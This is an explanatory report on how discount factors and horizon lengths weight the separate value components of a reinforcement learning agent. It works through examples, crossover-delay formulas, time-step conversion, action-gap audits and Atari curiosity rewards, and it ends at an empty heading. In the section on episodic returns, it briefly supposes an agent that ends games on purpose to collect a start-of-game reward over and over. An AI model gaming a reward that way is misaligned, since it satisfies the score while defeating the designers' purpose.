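# How discount factors and horizon lengths weight the value components of a reinforcement learning agent

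## Value components, discount factors and horizons

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Most agents learn to predict a single total of future reward, but some learn to predict several totals at once. For example, a delivery robot might have one reward for delivering parcels and another for keeping clear of people. It would learn a separate prediction for each and take the action with the highest sum of the two predictions. Each reward, together with its prediction, is a *value component*.

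Any prediction of future reward needs a rule for how much the distant future counts, such as a discount factor or a horizon, and an agent's value components can have different rules. A component that counts more of the future can outweigh one with larger rewards per step, so the choice of discount factor or horizon also affects the relative weight of the components.

### One reward and one discount factor

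The agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, takes an *action* and receives a reward. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward immediately after the current action and r₁ is the reward one step later. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps of delay adds 0.35 to the return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent as short-sighted when γ is close to zero and as giving future rewards more weight when γ is close to one.

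A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* predicts the return from following a policy. The form used to choose actions is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *greedy choice* in a state is the action with the highest Q.

Even with a single reward function, γ can change which action is greedy. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The return for going right is therefore 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.5 this is 12.5, so the agent goes right. It falls to 4.5 both at γ = 0.1, where the gain of 50 is heavily discounted, and at γ = 0.9, where the later loss nearly cancels the gain. Right is the greedy choice only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A higher γ gives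 more weight to later losses as well as later gains, so it doesn't always make the agent more willing to wait for a larger reward.

Discounting expresses how much the future matters, but it also has a purely mathematical purpose. If a task never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the return stays finite and the standard procedure for computing values converges. That procedure repeatedly replaces each value estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next, and each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

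### Effective horizon and half-life

A discount factor of 0.99 is hard to picture, so practitioners convert it into a number of steps called the *effective horizon*. If a component receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this return is 100, the same as from 100 undiscounted steps followed by nothing, so the effective horizon is 100 steps. The discount factor can also be derived from the horizon. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), the designer picks a horizon of τ steps and then sets γ = 1 − 1/τ.

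*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) points out that discounting can also be read as a constant probability of 1 − γ of termination at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then behaves as if it faced a 1% risk of termination per step, so it can expect to collect rewards for 100 steps, the same number as before.

The *half-life* is the delay after which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Solving γᵗ = ½ for t gives ln 0.5 / ln γ. For discount factors near 1, the half-life is about 69% of the effective horizon.

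| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life in steps | Share of total weight inside the effective horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 65% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 63% | 4,603 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon by ten, from 100 steps to 1,000. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. The first m steps carry a share of 1 − γᵐ of the total weight, so at γ = 0.99 more than a third of the weight falls after the first 100 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives the 1 − γᵐ formula for an agent that discounts past rewards instead of future ones.

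Papers define the effective horizon differently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε = 0.5 this is the half-life, and with ε = 0.01 it is the last column of the table. The reported horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99 could therefore be 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the definition. In this report, the effective horizon is always 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps in this case. Readers also need to know how long a step is to interpret a horizon given in steps. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 100 steps take ten seconds.

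### Several value components in one agent

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares as its test case. The rabbit has two drives, the usual word for value components in an animal, which are to find food and to avoid a wolf. A single value function for the whole problem has to distinguish 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 combinations of positions. Separate value functions, one for rabbit and food and one for rabbit and wolf, need only 625 each. This reduction grows quickly with the number of things that matter to the agent, and is one of the main reasons for building agents this way.

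Such an agent has a *value head* for each component, which predicts that component's return for every available action. An *aggregator* combines the heads and picks the action. Usually it takes a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = Σₖ wₖ Qₖ(s, a)

The subscript k indexes the components. Each coefficient wₖ is an *explicit weight*, a number by which the designer multiplies component k before summing. Each Qₖ has a discount factor γₖ, and these can differ between components. If all the components share one discount factor γ, the unweighted sum of their returns equals the return of the summed reward, because the same power of γ multiplies every reward that arrives at a given step. With unequal discount factors this equality fails, and in general the total is not the return of any single reward discounted by a single fixed γ.

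A simplified version of the rabbit's problem shows how the aggregator combines the components' values. Suppose the rabbit is in its burrow and both explicit weights are 1. If it goes out, it finds food after two steps (a reward of 1 for the food component) and meets the wolf after ten (a reward of −1 for the safety component). If it stays in, both components receive 0. With γ = 0.9 for both, going out is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to the food component and −0.9¹⁰ ≈ −0.35 to the safety component. The sum is 0.46, so the rabbit goes out.

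If the safety component's discount factor rises to 0.99 and nothing else changes, the wolf ten steps away counts for −0.90, the sum falls to −0.09, and the rabbit stays in. To get the same decision with both discount factors at 0.9, the designer would have to multiply the safety component by more than 2.3. A component's *implied weight* is the influence its discount factor gives it on a choice when the explicit weights stay fixed.

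In each case, the choice depends on the *action gap*, the difference between a component's values for going out and staying in, rather than on the size of those values. In Simpkins and Isbell's full version, the safety component also earns 0.1 for every step without a wolf, and the rabbit reappears and carries on after an encounter. With both changes added to the example, staying in is worth 1 to the safety component at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. But most of that increase applies to both actions and cancels in the comparison, so the safety component's action gap rises only from 0.38 to 0.99.

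### Where the design came from

The practice of summing component values comes from work on modular agents. *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) presents an algorithm that finds approximate solutions to problems with several simultaneous goals. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes subagents that each have their own reward and pass their action values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. Simpkins and Isbell regard the two methods as equivalent. Separate discounting has a different source, the Horde architecture of Sutton and colleagues, which runs many small learners, called demons, in parallel on one robot. Each demon has its own policy, reward and termination function, which acts as a discount factor and may vary from state to state. Sutton and colleagues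 give the example of a race in which the runner's spouse may care less about when the race ends than about when the runner gets home for dinner, so two predictions about the same events can stop at different points. However, the demons learn separate values, and Horde does not add these up to choose an action. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combines summing with separate discounting in a model of people walking through a virtual room. The model has modules for following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles, each with its own reward and discount factor, and it sums their values.

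In that model, the value of heading for an object is r × γᵈ, where r is the reward and d is the distance to the object. The rabbit calculation above has the same form. Zhang and colleagues picture each object as a bump or dent in a surface. The reward sets its height or depth, and the discount factor sets how far its slope extends. A modest reward with a wide slope can steer the walker from across the room, where a large reward with a narrow slope has almost no effect.

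A component's influence on choices depends on its learning rule as well as on its weight and discount factor. Two common rules are *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. Q-learning updates a head's estimate as if the agent will take whatever action is best for that component alone from the next step on. This is usually false in a summed agent. The food head would value a square as though the rabbit could run straight from there to the food, when the safety head will often turn it aside. Sarsa instead uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that using Sarsa in every subagent leads to a policy that is optimal for the agent as a whole, and that separate Q-learning does not.

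### The unwritten weight

Designers debate and document wₖ and the reward scales, but they tend to treat γₖ as a technical setting. Simpkins and Isbell's paper is entirely about components with incomparable reward scales, and reports that the summed agent settled at a clearly lower score after the wolf-avoidance reward was multiplied by ten. It mentions the discount rate in half a sentence and keeps it at 0.9 throughout. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, also built a summed agent. They used one discount factor for all heads and tuned it together with the step size, which controls how fast the network learns. Zhang and colleagues call the discount factor "frequently overlooked" and observe that it is a fixed part of the environment in standard models. According to Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement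 Learning*, researchers adopted fixed discounting largely for practical reasons, and nobody has established that it suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences. Treating the discount factor as a technical setting may do little harm in a game with a single score, where designers can try several values and keep the one that wins. In an agent with several components, the same tuning shifts influence from one component to another. It is unclear why the discount factor gets so much less scrutiny than an explicit weight when it can overturn a decision just as surely.

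The question also matters to people who study values that nobody designed as separate components. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes a trained agent, human or artificial, as a collection of value-like influences ("shards") that compete to control its actions. Reinforcement forms these influences, and particular contexts activate them (CHAI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022). The theory is speculative, and the overview post *Shard Theory* says it will probably not work out. The evidence is firmer for the more modest claim that one agent can have several learned values. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target first and then on another. When they offered the agents pairs of objects outside the training tasks,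 the value an agent had learned for features of its first target still affected its choices after the second stage. They used one network design and did not vary horizons. But if larger agents also come to act on several learned values, those values may well have different horizons, which no list of settings will record.

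## Calculating how much weight a horizon gives a component

The weight that a horizon gives a component depends on what a decision changes and when, so the same discount factor can leave a component's influence unchanged in one decision and multiply it by a hundred in another.

The example throughout is an animal with two drives. Drive A, for food, has a discount factor of 0.9 and so an effective horizon of 10 steps. Drive B, for safety, has a discount factor of 0.99 and so an effective horizon of 100 steps. Each step in a meadow gives a reward of 1 to A only, and each step in a burrow gives a reward of 0.2 to B only. Both explicit weights are 1, so by reward per step alone, food counts five times as much as safety.

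### From values to action gaps

A steady reward of r per step has a value of r/(1 − γ). Living in the meadow forever therefore gives A a value of 1/0.1 = 10, and living in the burrow forever gives B a value of 0.2/0.01 = 20. B has twice the weight of A only when the animal is choosing between those two lives.

The aggregator prefers action a₁ to action a₂ when the weighted action gaps add up to more than zero:

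Σₖ wₖ Δₖ > 0, where Δₖ = Qₖ(s, a₁) − Qₖ(s, a₂)

Here Δₖ is the action gap of component k. Researchers also use this quantity to explain agents' decisions. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as Reward Difference eXplanation, which has one entry per component.

The component with the larger values can have the smaller gap between them. Suppose the animal can move between meadow and burrow at every step without penalty, and its heads learned by Q-learning, so that each head's estimate is based on taking the best actions for its own drive from the next step on. The food head's value is 10 for the meadow and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the burrow. The safety head's value is 20 for the burrow and 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 for the meadow. The safety head's values are about twice as large as the food head's, but its gap is only 0.2 and the food head's is 1, so the animal goes to the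 meadow.

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained an agent with a single reward function on a chain of 50 states, then repeated the training with extra rewards that raised every action value by 100. The agent's performance did not change significantly. Nor did it change when they made all rewards a hundred times larger, which multiplies every gap between action values by the same number. In an agent with several components, rescaling only one of them does change the outcome, because the gaps in the others stay the same.

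### What the choice changes

When two drives favor different actions, the agent follows the drive with the larger weighted gap in value between those actions. The size of each gap depends on which rewards the choice affects.

The simplest choice affects only the current step. The animal spends one step in the meadow or one in the burrow, and its life continues in the same way afterwards. The gap is then r, whatever γ is, because discounting only shrinks later rewards. A wins by 1 to 0.2, and B's long horizon contributes nothing. If the animal can move freely, as above, every choice is of this kind. It therefore stays in the meadow for ever, one step at a time, although a single permanent choice would have sent it to the burrow. (In Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent puts off work in favour of play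 for the same reason.)

A choice can also determine which of two single rewards arrives after d steps, and each component's gap is then rγᵈ. If one path leads to a single step of grazing and another to a single step of shelter, both ten steps away, A's gap is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and B's is 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. At 17 steps B's gap is slightly larger than A's, and at 50 steps B's is 0.12 and A's is 0.005. Zhang and colleagues use this form in their model of walkers. Their model also adds the contributions of all objects of the same type, so a component's influence depends on how many there are. Three identical targets at the same distance, for example, triple the target module's gap.

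The formula rγᵈ applies when the choice determines whether the reward arrives at all. If the choice only postpones the reward by one step, the two options differ in value by rγᵈ − rγᵈ⁺¹, or rγᵈ(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ is 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B. A long horizon weakens a component in this kind of choice, because a reward loses little value by arriving slightly later. B outweighs A in choices about a one-step postponement only when the rewards are at least 42 steps away.

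Many choices affect a run of consecutive steps. For a run of n steps that starts now, the gap is the value of a permanent stream minus the value of the part that begins n steps later:

r/(1 − γ) − γⁿ r/(1 − γ) = r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

When the choice is between ten steps in the meadow and ten in the burrow, A outweighs B by 6.5 to 1.9. B outweighs A only if the stay lasts at least 69 steps. By then A's gap has almost reached its maximum of 10, so B's gap must reach half its maximum of 20, which it does at its half-life of 69 steps.

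If the change is permanent, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the gap becomes r/(1 − γ). The steady-reward formula needs no correction only in this case, and B comes out ahead, 20 to 10.

The last column of the table shows the effect of the horizons alone. It is B's gap divided by A's, after removing the fivefold difference in reward per step. B determines the agent's choice whenever this ratio is greater than 5.

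| What the choice changes | Gap | A | B | Implied weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, now | r | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One reward after 10 steps | rγ¹⁰ | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.6 |
| One reward after 17 steps | rγ¹⁷ | 0.167 | 0.169 | 5.1 |
| One reward after 50 steps | rγ⁵⁰ | 0.005 | 0.12 | 117 |
| The next 10 steps | r(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The next 69 steps | r(1 − γ⁶⁹)/(1 − γ) | 9.99 | 10.00 | 5.0 |
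| Every step from now on | r/(1 − γ) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The implied weight can't exceed 10, the ratio of the two effective horizons, for changes that start now, but it has no upper limit for a single delayed reward. A designer who checks only the permanent case can therefore miss how heavily B counts in choices about delayed rewards. If B's reward were 0.05 per step instead of 0.2, A would outweigh B in every choice about a stay that starts now, including the permanent one (10 to 5), but B would still outweigh A in any choice between single rewards 32 or more steps away.

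Real choices often involve both delay and duration. A stay of n steps that begins after d steps has a gap of rγᵈ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). For a ten-step stay in one place or the other, starting 20 steps from now, the gap is 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so postponing the stay reverses the decision.

### The crossover delay

The delay at which two components count equally follows from setting their weighted gaps for a single reward equal:

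w_A r_A γ_Aᵈ = w_B r_B γ_Bᵈ

Dividing both sides by w_B r_B γ_Aᵈ gives (γ_B/γ_A)ᵈ = w_A r_A / (w_B r_B), and taking logarithms gives the *crossover delay*:

d = ln(w_A r_A / (w_B r_B)) / ln(γ_B / γ_A)

In the example, this is ln 5 / ln 1.1 ≈ 16.9, so B is ahead from 17 steps on. Because γ_B/γ_A is 1.1, each step of delay raises B's influence relative to A's by 10%, and after 17 steps B has made up its fivefold disadvantage. For penalties, the formula uses absolute values. If γ_B is larger than γ_A and the result is negative, B is ahead at every delay. If the discount factors are equal, there is no crossover, because delay shrinks both gaps at the same rate.

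For longer stays, the value of the whole stay at its start replaces each r in the formula. For a stay of ten steps, those values are 6.5 and 1.9, and B is ahead if the stay begins 13 or more steps from now.

The crossover delay depends only logarithmically on the explicit weights, so doubling A's weight adds only about 7 steps (from 17 to 25, after rounding each up). The shorter horizon has a much larger effect. Raising γ_A from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles A's effective horizon and moves the crossover from 17 steps to 40. Raising γ_B from 0.99 to 0.999 makes B's effective horizon ten times as long but moves the crossover only from 17 steps to 16. When one horizon is much longer than the other, the crossover delay is roughly the shorter effective horizon times the logarithm of the reward ratio, here 10 × 1.6 = 16 steps.

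The same change to γ_B raises B's gap for a permanent choice from 20 to 200, so lengthening an already long horizon can still have a large effect. An agent that has passed a test with single delayed rewards may behave very differently when its actions have lasting effects.

### Why an explicit weight cannot cancel a difference in discount factors

A designer who finds B too influential might reduce its explicit weight to restore the five-to-one balance of the rewards per step. The weight needed is 1 divided by the implied weight in the table: 1 for an immediate reward, 0.39 for a reward ten steps away, 0.009 for one 50 steps away, and 0.1 for a permanent change. Because the implied weight changes with every step of delay, no single explicit weight is right for all choices.

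Giving B a weight of 0.1 makes A outweigh it by 10 to 2 for permanent changes, as intended. Multiplying each component's return by 1 − γ, a common way of rescaling, has the same effect on the balance. But for a single immediate reward, A outweighs B by 50 to 1, so safety has almost no influence on immediate decisions. At a delay of 50 steps, B still outweighs A, by 0.012 to 0.005. The weight moves the crossover delay from 17 steps to 42, but it restores the five-to-one balance only for single rewards about 24 steps away. B is too weak for nearer rewards and too strong for more distant ones.

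The general proof is short. Suppose a fixed weighted sum of two returns, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, behaved like one return with a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ. Delaying everything by one step multiplies V₁ by γ₁ and V₂ by γ₂, and it would have to multiply the sum by γ_Σ:

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ_Σ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

This holds for all values of V₁ and V₂ only if w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ. If neither weight is zero, the weights cancel, leaving γ₁ = γ₂ = γ_Σ. Pitis derives the same two equations from axioms about rational preferences, including time consistency, and concludes that no aggregate can satisfy all the axioms when the components may have different discount factors.

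A weight that changes over time can do what a fixed one cannot. The contribution of step t to the total can be rewritten as

γ_Aᵗ r_A + γ_Bᵗ r_B = γ_Bᵗ [(γ_A/γ_B)ᵗ r_A + r_B]

The animal is therefore equivalent to one that discounts everything at 0.99 and multiplies food rewards by a weight that starts at 1 and falls by about 9% per step. Feinberg and Shwartz use this type of reduction in *Mixed Criteria*, turning a problem with several discount factors into a standard one by adding the number of steps since the start to the state. They note that such problems arise naturally when several costs fall exponentially at unrelated rates, as the prices of different computer parts do.

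The falling weight also helps explain a result in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. For sums of this kind, a policy that applies the same rule at every step may fall short of the best achievable total by more than a fixed margin. But with finitely many states and actions, there is always an optimal policy that stops changing after some step. In the example, the weight on food eventually becomes so small that food affects the choice only when the available actions are equally good for safety.

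These complications don't arise when the components share one discount factor, as they do in some current robot learning. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to maximise a weighted sum of separate values, one for each subgoal of a long task. All the values use the same γ, so a subgoal with twice the weight of another counts twice as much for equal rewards at equal delays, whether the delay is one step or 500. If each subgoal had its own discount factor, the weights alone would no longer determine this ratio.

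### Converting discount factors when the time step changes

Because a discount factor applies per step, changing the length of a step changes the balance between components. Suppose a simulated version of the animal acts once a second, and its designer shortens the step to half a second to make its movements smoother. A reward ten seconds away is now 20 steps away instead of ten. At ten steps, A won by 0.35 to 0.18. At 20 steps, with the same discount factors, A's gap is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and B's is 0.2 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.16, so B wins, even though the rewards and the world are the same. The crossover delay is still 17 steps, but that is now 8.5 seconds instead of 17.

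To prevent this, two half-length steps must discount as much as one old step did. This requires γ_new² = γ_old, so the designer should take the square root of each discount factor: 0.949 for A and 0.995 for B. The general rule is

γ_new = γ_old^(new step length / old step length)

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, derive this rule from a return defined in continuous time. They show that it keeps the horizon roughly constant in seconds, whereas an unconverted γ shortens the horizon as the steps get shorter. Their derivation also multiplies the reward per step by the step length, so that a second in the meadow earns the same total as before. This scaling is right for rewards that accumulate over time, but a one-off reward, such as a collision penalty, should stay unchanged, because halving the step does not double the number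 of collisions. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, rescaled only some parts of a robot arm's reward when they changed the simulator's time step, to preserve the balance between the parts.

Mistakes are easier to avoid if the discount factor is stated per second from the start, as in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024). A factor of 0.5 per second looks very short-sighted, but for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds it amounts to 0.98 per step. De Asis and Sutton also point out that the usual definition of the return is inconsistent because it counts the first reward in full, although in a physical system that reward arrives one step after the decision. Their correction discounts the first reward by one step too. With a single discount factor and steps of fixed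 length, this multiplies the whole return by a constant and changes no decisions. In a summed agent, it multiplies component A by 0.9 and component B by 0.99, which shifts the balance toward B by exactly one step of discounting. The shift is small when a step lasts 30 milliseconds and large when it lasts a day.

The calculation needs more care when steps vary in length. De Asis and Sutton simulated a motor controller with irregular steps, including a 1% chance of a pause of about a second, and raised γ to the power of the elapsed time. If a summed agent with 40-millisecond steps counted such a pause as one step instead of 25, it would overstate the value of everything after the pause by a factor of 12.5 for A and 1.3 for B. A, the short-horizon component, would therefore gain influence whenever the system paused.

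Conversion preserves what the agent values but does not guarantee that the agent learns well. Farrahi and Mahmood tested the rule with two common algorithms, PPO and SAC. With PPO on a simulated arm, converting γ to shorter steps reduced performance, so they recommend converting only when steps get longer. With SAC, the best γ at 16 milliseconds was about 0.85, far from the usual 0.99, and converting 0.99 made performance more sensitive to the step length. On a physical arm, however, they tuned γ to 0.92 at 40 milliseconds, and converting it to 0.79 at 120 milliseconds restored almost all of the lost performance.

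These experiments scored agents on undiscounted reward, so γ served only to speed up learning. In an agent with several horizons, γ also determines what the agent chooses once it has learned. A designer who departs from the conversion rule to improve learning should at least recalculate the crossover delays in seconds and check that they are still acceptable.

### Auditing an agent by its action gaps

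The formulas apply when the designer knows what each action changes. This is often unclear in a trained agent, but the designer can measure the gaps directly from the agent's value heads. A basic audit has five steps.

1. Run the trained agent in situations like those it will face, without further learning and without random exploratory actions.
2. At every decision, log each head's value for each available action, multiplied by its explicit weight.
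3. For each head, subtract its value for the best alternative from its value for the chosen action. The best alternative is the action with the second-highest total.
4. Remove one head at a time from the sum and check whether a different action comes out on top. If so, that head decided the action.
5. Count how often each head decides, separately for choices with immediate, delayed and lasting consequences.

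Logging values would be misleading here. In the example with free movement, B's value would be about 20 and A's about 10 in every state, even though A determines every action. The counts in the last step need not add up to 100%. If two heads rank the same action highest, removing either one may not change the choice, so neither may be counted. If two heads outweigh a third only when combined, removing either one changes the choice, so both are counted.

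The removal test is close to the *influence* metric of MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They work with continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, where there is no list of alternatives to compare. Their metric takes the direction in which the total value rises fastest as the action changes, and measures how much that direction and its steepness change without component i. Because the total is a sum, this simplifies to the slope of the component's own weighted value:

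influence of component i = λ ‖wᵢ ∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action and λ is a constant step size. The slope plays the same role as the action gap. A component with a large but nearly flat value has little influence. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a three-component example.

Experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues also show why an audit should keep individual decisions as well as averages. In one run of a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling at all but two points. At one of those points, the robot was about to fall into a pit and the penalty took over. Averaging over the run would make the penalty look as if it hardly mattered. Influence also changes during training. Early on, the penalty for falling dominated and the robot tended to stand still. When the researchers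 started the penalty's weight near zero and raised it gradually to 1, the robot made significantly more forward progress early in training.

All components in those experiments share one discount factor, so the experiments don't show the effect of unequal horizons. The test needs only the heads' values, so it works just as well when the discount factors differ. To isolate the horizons' contribution, an auditor can train a second set of heads on the logged behaviour with one shared γ and repeat the count. The difference in horizons decided any choices that come out differently. This comparison holds only for the behaviour in the log. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values describe the current policy and don't predict what the agent would do after retraining with new weights.

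The gaps are also only as accurate as the heads' predictions. In the free-movement example, an error of 1% in B's value of 20 is as large as B's entire gap of 0.2. Shorter steps make this worse because gaps shrink in proportion to the step length while values do not, as Tallec and colleagues prove. Heads with low discount factors have a different problem. Van Seijen and colleagues attribute the poor learning of such agents to gaps that differ enormously in size from state to state, which a function that generalises across states represents badly. A short-horizon head may therefore have less influence far from its rewards than the formulas imply. Before trusting a head's gaps, it helps to compare its predictions with the discounted rewards that followed. MacGlashan and colleagues inspected the heads and found that one for crashes, whose reward is never positive, sometimes predicted a positive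 return.

Decomposed values can also help people who did not build the agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two user studies in which participants tried to identify agents' priorities. Seeing how the reward components contributed to single decisions was generally more useful for this than seeing a summary of an agent's behaviour in decisive states. When the agents' preferences differed only slightly, also seeing the summary improved participants' understanding further.

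## Choosing a horizon for each component

Rewards differ in ways that can justify different horizons. Some arrive long after the actions that cause them, some have noisier returns, some shrink as the agent learns, and some should stop counting when an episode ends. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play Atari games using two reward components, the game score and *curiosity*, a reward the agent generates in unfamiliar situations.

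### How late the consequences arrive

A component's horizon has to be long enough to connect an action with its consequences. In the Atari game Skiing, each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the player receives the whole reward at the end of the run. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses Skiing as a standard example of a game that requires a long horizon. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018).

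If a reward d steps away should keep a share f of its value, the discount factor must be f^(1/d). Keeping half the value over 300 steps requires γ = 0.9977, an effective horizon of 433 steps. At γ = 0.99, the same reward keeps only 5%. These agents usually act 15 times per second of play, so γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about seven seconds and γ = 0.999 gives a little over a minute.

The relevant delay is the time between a choice and the last consequence that should affect that choice. For a robot's collision penalty, this may be a second or two. A much longer horizon would then add little information about how to avoid the collision, but would still give the penalty more weight.

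### How noisy long returns are

Returns over longer horizons have higher variance because they sum more noisy rewards. If each step adds independent noise with variance σ² to the reward, the variance of the return is σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²), or roughly σ² times half the effective horizon. This is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999.

Whether this matters depends on what happens to the action gap. The number of sampled returns that a learner must average to detect a gap is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 has very different effects on this number:

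- For a choice that affects only the current step, the gap stays the same, so the learner needs ten times as many returns.
- For a permanent change, the gap grows tenfold, so a tenth as many are enough.
- For a single reward 300 steps away, the learner needs about 23 times fewer, because at γ = 0.99 the reward has almost vanished.

For a single reward after d steps, the number of returns required is smallest when γ² = d/(d + 1), which gives an effective horizon of about 2(d + 1) steps. The best horizon for a delay of 300 steps is therefore about 600 steps. A horizon of 1,000 steps requires only 12% more returns, but a horizon of 100 steps requires about 26 times as many. Real learners replace much of the sampled return with their own value estimates, which reduces noise but introduces bias, so the rule is only a starting point for tuning.

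The Atari results show the same trade-off. Badia and colleagues gave an earlier agent, R2D2, a discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to a horizon of 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes. Its average score on Skiing was −4,596, close to the human benchmark of −4,337 and far above the −17,098 of random play. But using this discount factor for every game made learning very unstable and lowered the final scores. Their agent, Agent57, passed the human benchmark on 51 of 57 games within 5 billion frames, but on Skiing only after 78 billion. They attribute the delay to the high variance of returns when the discount factor is high.

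### Whether the reward fades

Random network distillation, developed by Burda and colleagues, measures curiosity as a prediction error. A fixed network with random weights turns each game screen into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on the screens the agent has seen, learns to predict those numbers. The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) count this loss of signal among the method's serious drawbacks.

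A long horizon suits a curiosity reward badly, because distant rewards may be gone before the agent can collect them. Burda and colleagues train on 128 copies of the game at once, in batches of 128 steps per copy. A horizon of 100 steps is shorter than one batch, but a horizon of 1,000 steps spans about eight, and the prediction network learns from every one of them. A room that is unfamiliar when the agent sets out may be familiar by the time it arrives, because the agent has already visited it in other copies of the game.

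A short curiosity horizon also has a drawback, because it gives little weight to distant discoveries. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues report that their agent gets too little curiosity reward for saving keys and only rarely discovers this strategy. At γ = 0.99, the curiosity reward for a new room 500 steps away is discounted to 0.7% of its value, so the short horizon probably contributes to the problem.

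A curiosity reward doesn't have to fade over training. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) compare each observation with a memory of the current episode and empty that memory when a new episode starts, so places the agent has visited thousands of times become rewarding again. Fading is therefore no reason to give this agent a short horizon, although its most curious policies have one.

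### Where the return should stop

An Atari episode ends at "game over". An *episodic* return excludes rewards after that point, while a *non-episodic* return continues into the next game. Choosing an episodic return therefore also sets a horizon, because it is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero at the last step.

Burda and colleagues argue that curiosity rewards should be non-episodic. They imagine a player, Alice, who is considering a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over reduced all her future curiosity reward to zero, she would be too cautious to try. The actual penalty for a game over is having to replay the familiar early part of the game. They argue that rewards from the game's score should be episodic, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, end the game on purpose and repeat this forever.

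The effect of γ also depends on whether the return stops at the end of the episode. Suppose the curiosity reward is 0.1 per step, and a game over is followed by 50 familiar steps that give no reward. If the return stops at the end of the episode, a game over reduces it by 10 at γ = 0.99 and by 100 at γ = 0.999. The reductions are only 4.0 and 4.9 if the return continues into the next episode. Lengthening the horizon of an episodic component can therefore make an agent far more cautious, even if the rewards stay the same.

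### The random network distillation experiment

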